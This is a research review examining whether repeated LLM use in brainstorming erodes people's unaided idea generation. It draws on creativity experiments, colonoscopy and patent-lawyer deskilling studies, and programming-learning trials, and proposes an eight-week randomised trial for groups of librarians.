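A randomised trial by André Barcaui, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, is a good model for the last row. He assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored lower. The test measured memory, not idea generation, but researchers could use the same design with people learning to brainstorm.

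How often people use AI is a poor guide to which skills they stop practising. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, points out that two people can each consult an AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to come up with the main argument; only the second gives up practice at finding arguments.

### A test one minute later

The best evidence on how using AI affects later work without it comes from *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), which reports two preregistered experiments with 1,100 people in the US and UK. All participants worked alone.

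The first experiment, with 460 people, used the alternate uses task. Participants had two minutes per object to think of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **No help:** they saw only the object.
- **Ready ideas:** they also saw seven uses written by GPT-4o, which they could copy.
- **Strategies:** they saw seven suggestions from GPT-4o for how to think about the object, but no actual uses. These followed SCAMPER, a checklist of prompts such as substituting a part or combining the object with something else.

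Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute so that they would forget some of what they had seen. Finally, they had two minutes to think of uses for a new object without help. A version of GPT-3 that researchers had trained on people's judgements scored each idea's originality from 1 to 5. For the five objects in the experiment, its scores correlated with people's at 0.88 or more.

The second experiment, with 640 people, used the remote associates test, in which people look for a word that links three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". The test measures convergent thinking because each problem has only one right answer. People had a minute for each of three practice problems. Some got no help, some got GPT-4o's answer, and some got guidance, which was a list of words associated with each of the three words and encouragement to find the link themselves.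 After the same minute of Snake, everyone tried two more problems alone.

The table compares each kind of help with no help on the final, unaided test. Bold marks a statistically significant difference.

| Final test, without AI | After ready ideas or answers | After strategies or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of uses | No clear difference (*p* = 1.00) | **Lower** (*p* = 0.009) |
| Variety of each person's uses | No clear difference (*p* = 0.75) | **Lower** (*p* = 0.017) |
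| Word puzzles solved | No clear difference (*p* = 0.68) | **10.6 percentage points lower** (*p* = 0.005) |

The number of ideas people wrote on the final test did not differ significantly between the three conditions (*p* = 0.57), but the ideas from people who had seen strategies were less original and more alike.

Kumar and colleagues also estimated how varied a group's ideas would be. Participants worked alone, so the researchers drew seven ideas at random from people in the same condition, measured how different they were, and repeated this 150 times. During practice, the three conditions were about equally varied. On the final test, ideas were more alike among people who had seen strategies, but not among people who had seen ready ideas. The researchers give no significance test for the final-test comparison, and repeated draws from the same pool of ideas don't add new evidence.

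These effects are not large. Based on the published test statistic, the three conditions account for at most about 2% of the variation in people's originality rankings in the final test. The gap in the word puzzles is easier to notice, although it could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percentage points. The analysis seems to treat each person's two answers as if they came from different people, but correcting this would change the conclusion only if the two answers were very closely related.

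Kumar and colleagues conclude that LLMs may hinder people's independent creativity, and their results support this for people who received strategies or guidance from the LLM. People who saw ready-made ideas or answers, which is closer to how most of the groups described above used AI, did not do significantly worse on any measure taken without the LLM. A small harm could still exist, since the first experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting even a moderate one.

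### Why coaching didn't protect people

Kumar and colleagues found that AI coaching that offered strategies did more harm than AI that gave people answers. This is surprising, because people given strategies still have to think of the ideas themselves, which should keep them in practice. Several features of the experiments may explain the result.

People probably treated GPT-4o's ideas as optional. They saw seven per object but submitted only about five ideas in total, and their submissions scored about half a point lower for originality than GPT-4o's ideas. They could have scored higher by copying more, so many of them must have kept thinking for themselves, which gave them nearly the same practice as people who had no help.

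Strategies took longer to absorb, and people who got them wrote fewer ideas in the practice rounds than people without help. They may also have been more tired by the time they reached the test. The researchers acknowledge that the coaching messages were longer and took more effort, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

A strategy such as "combine it with something else" is also easier to carry over to the next task than a specific idea such as "turn it into a plant pot", which is little use when the next object is a pair of trousers. People who have just applied the same few strategies to three objects may apply them again to a fourth, and so produce a narrower set of ideas. Consistent with this, people who had seen strategies tended to write test ideas that more closely resembled their own practice ideas, though the difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.052).

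In the word puzzles, the guidance did the part of the work that people needed to practise. To link "shelf", "log" and "worm", people have to search their memory for words that go with each. GPT-4o did this search for them and left them to spot the overlap. In the test they had to search by themselves, which people without help had been doing all along. People who had received guidance also found the test harder than those who had no help, and their ratings of their own creativity fell more than twice as much.

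Finally, GPT-4o did little coaching. It sent one message per task, whether or not people wanted it, and they couldn't reply or ask questions. Nobody told them whether their answers to the puzzles were right. A tutor who responded to what each person tried might do better.

Kumar and colleagues found that help can make people do worse afterwards even when it leaves the thinking to them. This matters for the advice that AI should give groups hints instead of finished ideas, but it doesn't refute that advice, because they didn't test hints like those in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues. Those hints were three to five words long and came only when a team asked.

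### Three weeks later, and a month later

A minute of Snake can't tell us whether an effect lasts. Two studies waited longer.

Of these studies, "CreAItive Collaboration? Users' Misjudgment of AI-Creativity Affects Their Collaborative Performance" is the closest to group ideation because it tested people who had worked in pairs. According to OwnYourAI's *CreAltive Collaboration?*, a summary by a company that sells AI services, the pairs did the alternate uses task with or without ChatGPT (GPT-4). People did the task without ChatGPT immediately afterwards and again three weeks later.

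Pairs with ChatGPT had about as many ideas as pairs without it, and their ideas were about as original, but they described them in less detail. They also gave less detail in an unaided test straight afterwards, but this difference had gone after three weeks. This pattern fits a carry-over effect without loss of skill. However, the results come from a seller's account of the research, which deserves some caution, and one short session is unlikely to destroy anyone's skill.

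The pairs also rejected 59% of ChatGPT's ideas. If people had leaned on it more heavily, the after-effects might have been larger.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave people more exposure to AI. They randomly assigned 31 of 61 students to use ChatGPT (GPT-4). Every day for a week, each student listed uses for an object in three minutes and proposed a solution to a product problem, such as new functions for a virtual reality headset. Everyone worked unaided on days 1 and 7, and only the ChatGPT group used it on days 2 to 6. On day 30, everyone listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey, again without ChatGPT.

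The table shows results for the alternate uses task. Novelty is the total over all of a person's ideas, so it also rises with the number of ideas. Higher similarity means the ideas were more alike.

| | Day 1, no AI | Days 2–6, average | Day 7, no AI | Day 30, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, never had ChatGPT | 7.5 | 21.9 | 13.0 | – |
| Novelty, ChatGPT group | 8.8 | 39.7 | 17.6 | – |
| Kinds of use, never had ChatGPT | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
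| Kinds of use, ChatGPT group | 6.8 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Similarity, never had ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Similarity, ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Students with ChatGPT scored much higher than those without it, but fell back to about the same level when they lost it. The results show no skill degradation, although Liu and colleagues warn of it and describe the drop as creativity reverting. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users were level with the others on usefulness and slightly ahead on novelty, though the novelty difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.053). In the product task, raters found their solutions significantly more useful than those of students who had never used ChatGPT.

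The novelty results for day 30 are confusing. The text reports no difference, consistent with the averages of 2.40 and 2.56 in one table, but another table shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead (*p* = 0.038). The most likely reason is that one table gives the average novelty per idea and the other gives each person's total, in which case the former users scored higher because they wrote more ideas. Neither result suggests that they had become worse at generating ideas.

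In *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, birolbaskan describes how the study went viral with the much stronger claim that recent ChatGPT users may have suffered permanent harm. A study of five days of use can't support that claim, and the students' scores, if anything, suggest the opposite. But with about 30 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a moderate loss either.

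### Do people's ideas stay alike?

Liu and colleagues found one effect that seemed to last. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the other students' ideas (a similarity of 0.39 against 0.33). That gap was a little under half the average gap while they had ChatGPT. A count of shared strings of text showed the same pattern.

If the effect is real, a group whose members have all picked up the same habits from an LLM will come up with fewer different ideas, even when nobody is using the LLM.

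There are several reasons for doubt. The gap in similarity was smaller on day 7 (0.03) than on day 30 (0.06), which is odd for an effect that ought to fade. On a map of the ideas, the two groups' ideas were spread equally widely on day 7, although the researchers write that the narrowing continued. The day-30 result comes from a single object. Each idea also enters the similarity score many times, once for every idea it was compared with, so an ordinary significance test would make the gap look more certain than it is.

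A simpler possible explanation is that some students used ChatGPT during the day-30 test, which was a survey rather than a laboratory session. Students who had got used to ChatGPT may have been more tempted to open it. If even a few did, we would expect their group to write more ideas, with more total novelty and more overlap, which is roughly what the tables show. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but a supervised test would have ruled it out.

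The evidence from Kumar and colleagues only partly fits this. Their participants' ideas stayed similar after they were given strategies but not after ready-made ideas, which are closer to what ChatGPT gives people who ask it for uses for a brick. However, those participants saw only 21 ideas in six minutes, while the students in the other experiment used ChatGPT for five days.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of how similar people's work becomes when they use AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of the same analysis, puts the average effect at *d* = 0.33, which is fairly small. They also looked separately at the studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more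 uniform*, reports that the similarity seemed to carry over to these tasks. The two researchers call this evidence preliminary, since only a few studies tested it. Those few may well include the two experiments described here, so their analysis isn't necessarily a separate confirmation. They also stress that people whose ideas have become more alike have not necessarily become less creative.

### Nobody has tested groups that use AI for weeks

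The librarians care most about what will happen if they bring an LLM into every planning meeting for a year. No published experiment appears to have measured how well group members generate ideas alone after repeated sessions with AI.

Some studies come close to answering this question. The pairs who used ChatGPT took unaided tests, but they had used it for only one short session. The students in Liu and colleagues' study used it for five days, but they worked alone. Among the group studies described earlier, *Out of sync* followed student teams through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate, and the Shenzhen study followed debating teams for four weeks. Neither tested what the students could do without AI.

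Research on AI and thinking in general isn't much further along. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical studies of harm from digital technology. Only 21 dealt with modern AI tools, and these relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The search ended in August 2025. It also excluded studies that found only benefits, so the review can't show whether AI does more harm than good.

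Self-reports are especially weak evidence of whether people now come up with fewer ideas of their own, because people often misremember which ideas were theirs. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), people listed five short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. They did some of this alone and some with a chatbot. When asked a week later whether each idea and each sentence had come from them or from the AI, they often got it wrong.

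*The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that people who keep relying on AI for creative work will become worse at finding ideas and less confident in their creativity. The paper compares AI to search engines, which may lead people to remember less, and satellite navigation, which may weaken their sense of direction. These parallels make the hypothesis worth testing, but the paper proposes tests without reporting results. Parallels with older technology can also mislead. Researchers once reported that having a smartphone nearby impairs people's thinking, but Žnidarič and colleagues note that recent meta-analyses often find no effect distinguishable from zero.

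Studies in medicine, patent work and programming have looked at skills over longer periods. For idea generation, we have to design the trial ourselves.

### What the missing trial would look like

Researchers would recruit groups of four and first test every member alone, without AI. They would then randomly assign whole groups to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

- **Groups with AI** meet for 40 minutes a week, work on a new problem each time and use an LLM as they like.
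- **Groups without AI** meet as often and work on the same problems.
- **No sessions:** people take the tests but do not meet.

The trial can't answer the question without the last condition. If members of the groups without AI end up ahead of members of the groups with AI, the AI may have made people worse, or the others may have improved through practice while AI users stayed the same. Only people who did no sessions can show how scores change without practice. The table shows the results each explanation would produce. Each figure is the change in the number of good ideas a person has in ten minutes.

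| Invented figures | Groups with AI | Groups without AI | No sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| AI users miss out on practice | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| AI users lose skill | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A trial that compared only the first two columns would show a gap in each of the last two rows, and newspapers would probably report both gaps as people losing their creativity.

Everyone would take the unaided test again a few days after the last session and three months later. If AI users were behind after a few days but had caught up after three months, the gap would be a carry-over effect, and it would count as loss of skill only if it lasted. Participants would take the tests in a supervised room without phones or laptops, and the researchers would vary the order of the problems so that a hard one didn't always come last.

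The tests should include a realistic problem as well as the alternate uses task, because listing uses for an object such as a brick covers only a small part of the librarians' work. They should also cover choosing among ideas, because the AI may take over that too. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024), a study of people designing advertisements, paired the alternate uses task with an anagram test of convergent thinking. Anagrams are quick to score, but picking the best of ten ideas that experts have already rated would be closer to the choices librarians make.

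Raters who don't know which condition each person was in would score that person's ideas. The researchers would also pool the unaided lists of each group's four members, as in a nominal group, and count the different ideas. If members had become more alike without becoming worse individually, the pooled lists would contain fewer different ideas while each person's score stayed the same. Finally, every group that had met would hold one session together without AI, because members may keep their own skill at finding ideas but get out of the habit of building on each other's.

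To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups with and without AI, the trial needs about 37 groups of four in each condition, or 148 people per condition. Another 148 people who do no sessions bring the total to 444. This estimate assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the scores of people in the same group and 0.6 between a person's first test and later ones. *Too Late to Prune* also had 444 students, so researchers can recruit this many for a single session. Keeping them for five months is harder, and the researchers should start with well over 500 to allow for people who drop out.

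Even this trial would only compare more LLM use with less, because participants will use LLMs outside the sessions and the researchers could only ask them to log it. Eight weeks may also be too short for skilled people to lose much. The trial would need both experienced people, who have a skill to lose, and beginners, who are still learning it, and a clear answer for each group would take twice as many participants.

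## What does other work show about losing skills to AI, and what prevents it?

Nobody has tested whether groups get worse at generating ideas after months of using AI, but researchers have tested doctors, lawyers and programmers without their AI tools. Some of these studies lasted much longer than any brainstorming experiment. Their results conflict on whether people lose skills they already have, and give more reason to worry about beginners.

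### Doctors looking for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software. Scientific American reports that each had already done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and that the software was available only on some days.

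*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports a study that compared only the colonoscopies doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

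The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the season or in the kind of patient could explain part of the fall. The published range may also understate the uncertainty, because it matches a calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent, even though the same 19 doctors did them all.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Bold marks a significant difference from the period before AI.

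| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | **39.5%** | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the tests explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If they are right, the Polish result is a temporary carry-over effect rather than a loss of skill.

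Other explanations are possible. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it less and lost less skill as a result. Their results also don't rule out a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors kept learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies after they stopped using the AI.

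### Patent lawyers after three months

Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* Patent lawyers turn an inventor's notes into a precise description of what an invention covers. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use an AI drafting tool in their daily work for three months. They planned to give the tool to about two lawyers for every one without it, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025).

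All the lawyers also did the same test tasks, and independent attorneys marked their work without knowing who had AI. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days.

After 90 days, the researchers tested everyone's skill by having them correct patent drafts without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that senior lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Juniors, with less than seven years' experience, gained nothing on average, though their scores spread out in both directions. Yet juniors had improved more than seniors while using AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*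 that Autor warns young professionals of an "illusion of competence".

On average, the juniors who used AI didn't lose skill compared with those who worked without it. But only 24 juniors took the unaided test, seven of whom had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the true effect on juniors could be a gain or a loss of almost a full standard deviation. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the whole study, and Google supplied the tool, the money and most of the researchers.

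### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best-documented experiment on people who are still learning, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an add-on to the programming language Python that none of them had used before. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

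People who had used the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for people who hadn't (*d* = 0.74). The AI users weren't significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which makes sense because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

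| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
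| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or able programmers may have been the ones who asked for explanations, and they would have scored well anyway.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasted. The experiment also tested how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with AI agents, which do more of the work without waiting for questions.

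Their early trials also show how hard it is to test people without AI. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. This makes it more plausible that some students in Liu and colleagues' study opened ChatGPT during the day-30 survey.

### A year with cancer specialists, and two weaker studies

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year studying AI use in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. They describe harm that goes unnoticed at first, then becomes chronic, and finally changes how specialists see their own profession. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, summarise the result as early productivity gains and a gradual loss of expertise.

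This study is the closest in length to the librarians' year of planning meetings, so it could detect slow harm that a one-hour experiment would miss. But following specialists who use AI can't show how their skills would have changed without it. The study is better evidence of how a loss might develop than of how large it would be.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is much better known but provides weaker evidence. The researchers used EEG to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Only 18 people took part in the final session, when former ChatGPT users had to write unaided. ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, but less brain activity during a task may only mean that the task took less effort, and it doesn't measure what people can do.

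*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. Workers who trusted AI more said they thought less critically when using it, while those with more confidence in themselves said they thought more critically. This is also weak evidence of skill loss, because it comes from a single survey that relied on people's own reports and did not test their skills. Trust in AI may make people think less, or people may trust it most with tasks that need little thought.

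### Losing the practice

The usual explanation for these results is that people get less practice at whatever the AI does for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that people acquire a skill by working through the difficult parts of a task, so an assistant that removes the difficulty also removes the learning. It adds that someone can be an expert in one task and a beginner in another. Rosa, for example, may have run idea sessions for years and still be a beginner at judging ideas for a phone app.

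The explanation could apply to skilled people too. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when software marked polyps for them. Doctors who search less on days with AI may also search less on other days.

Group ideation has several steps that an LLM can take over, and members would lose different practice at each one.

| Step | How the LLM takes it over | What members practise less |
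|---|---|---|
| Producing ideas | It supplies most of the list | Searching on after the obvious ideas run out |
| Voicing ideas | People try ideas out in a private chat | Sharing a half-formed idea with colleagues |
| Building on ideas | It combines and develops the suggestions | Listening and adding to what others said |
| Judging ideas | It ranks the list or argues for a favourite | Comparing ideas and defending a choice |

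An LLM that takes over one step may give people more practice at another. If it supplies twenty ideas, the librarians have more to compare than if they had thought of four themselves. Similarly, the senior patent lawyers may have got better at correcting drafts because they had probably spent three months checking the AI's. Junior lawyers may have known too little to learn from that.

Members of a group may also get unequal amounts of practice. If Tom always writes the prompts and Lena always accepts the result, Lena loses more practice than he does. But she may have been getting little practice before if she already left the thinking to her colleagues.

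### Is finding ideas like finding polyps?

Looking for adenomas and generating ideas are both searches. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, and a group never learns which ideas it missed. AI also makes it tempting to stop either search early.

But the Polish doctors each did about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, besides those they did with it, while the librarians may hold one idea session a month. The librarians probably develop much of their ability to find ideas in the rest of their work and lives, so using an LLM in the meeting takes away only a small part of their practice. The risk of losing skill is greater if they also use one for emails, reports and event plans.

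The tasks also differ in what counts as success. A laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but a problem such as attracting teenagers has many good answers. The colonoscopy software marks where the doctor should look, whereas even a bad idea from an LLM can help Rosa by leading her to a good one of her own. However, an LLM can find ideas, choose among them and write the proposal, so a group can hand over much more of its work than a doctor can to software that does only one thing.

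So the colonoscopy studies are a reason to test experienced groups, but we can't use them to estimate how much skill those groups would lose. The patent experiment is closer to the judging step. The programming experiment is probably the best guide for Amina, the library's trainee, because she hasn't yet learned to run an idea session.

### When people learned from AI

In other experiments, people performed better on their own after using AI. Riva and colleagues describe a supervised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with ordinary AI tools. The AI users scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests and were still ahead a week later. Students who asked the AI to explain things kept more of the gain than those who had it write for them, but the students chose how to use it, so the type of use may not have caused the difference.

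In another trial, 194 physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor designed for teaching than from a class that used active learning. Law students who used AI early in a legal assignment also did better later, after the researchers took the AI away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

Evidence from workplaces is mixed. Riva and colleagues report on a company that gave 5,172 customer support agents an assistant trained on the chats of its best performers. When the assistant was down, agents kept part of the productivity they had gained. But in a trial with 573 participants, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better work but did not get better at answering technical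 questions on their own.

In most of these cases, people learned when the AI explained or demonstrated something they didn't know. It's less clear what an LLM would teach the librarians about coming up with ideas. It could show them useful questions, such as who else a problem affects, but in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, strategies from an AI made people's later ideas less original.

### Tools that guide instead of answering

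The best evidence that limiting an AI's help can prevent harm comes from a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Riva and colleagues report that, compared with students who never had access to GPT-4, those with unrestricted access got 48% higher marks in maths practice but 17% lower marks in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented this loss.

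An LLM can help people come up with ideas by asking questions instead of making suggestions, even though there is no known solution to hold back as there is in maths tutoring. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a creativity experiment in which an LLM that drew out people's own ideas preserved the quality of the ideas and people's feeling that the ideas were theirs, though people found the work harder. They also warn that restrictions can discourage weaker learners, and that people can get around them by opening another chatbot.

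### Showing people how much they rely on AI

Maier and colleagues therefore left the AI unrestricted and tried to change how people used it. In their online experiment, 704 participants practised calculating with fractions, then took a test without AI. During practice, the AI gave only guidance unless participants asked for the full answer.

Some people got metacognitive feedback, which is information that helps people notice and manage their own thinking. Between problems, they saw a message showing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to think about whether they understood. Some earned points for relying less on the AI: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. Some people got both, some got neither, and another group had no AI.

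The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). People who would otherwise have got 50% of the test right would get about 60% right with the feedback. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either result.

The result is promising and the experiment was large, but it covered only one short session of arithmetic. The fixed warning in *Too Late to Prune* reduced copying without getting teams to think of more ideas themselves. The feedback in this experiment worked better, perhaps because it told people about their own behaviour. Nobody has tried such feedback with groups. An LLM could, for example, tell the librarians that it had supplied 16 of their 20 ideas and ask what they would add.

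Prompts to reflect may also lose their effect over time. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested them in single sessions. People who see the same message many times may dismiss it without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings. They may also come to reflect only when prompted. And a workplace that rewards speed may switch to a tool that doesn't interrupt.

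### Practising without AI

The simplest remedy is to keep doing some of the work without AI, but the evidence for it is weak. The Polish doctors regularly did examinations without AI, and their results in those examinations fell. Doing some work unaided may therefore not be enough, at least while people use AI the rest of the time.

Riva and colleagues suggest that learners try a task themselves before consulting the AI, and that organisations measure people's unaided skill as well as the work they produce with AI. They say both proposals still need testing. The case for trying first is stronger for Amina than for Rosa, because beginners have the most to gain from the practice.

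The librarians could do both with little effort. Each person could write down ideas before anyone opens the LLM, so that everyone practices producing them, and the group could discuss and choose before asking for the LLM's opinion. Every few months they could hold a whole session without it, on a new problem, and keep the list of ideas. One poor session would mean little, since some problems are harder than others. But if the lists kept getting shorter or more alike, or the same person always had to get the group unstuck, the librarians would have a reason to use the LLM less.
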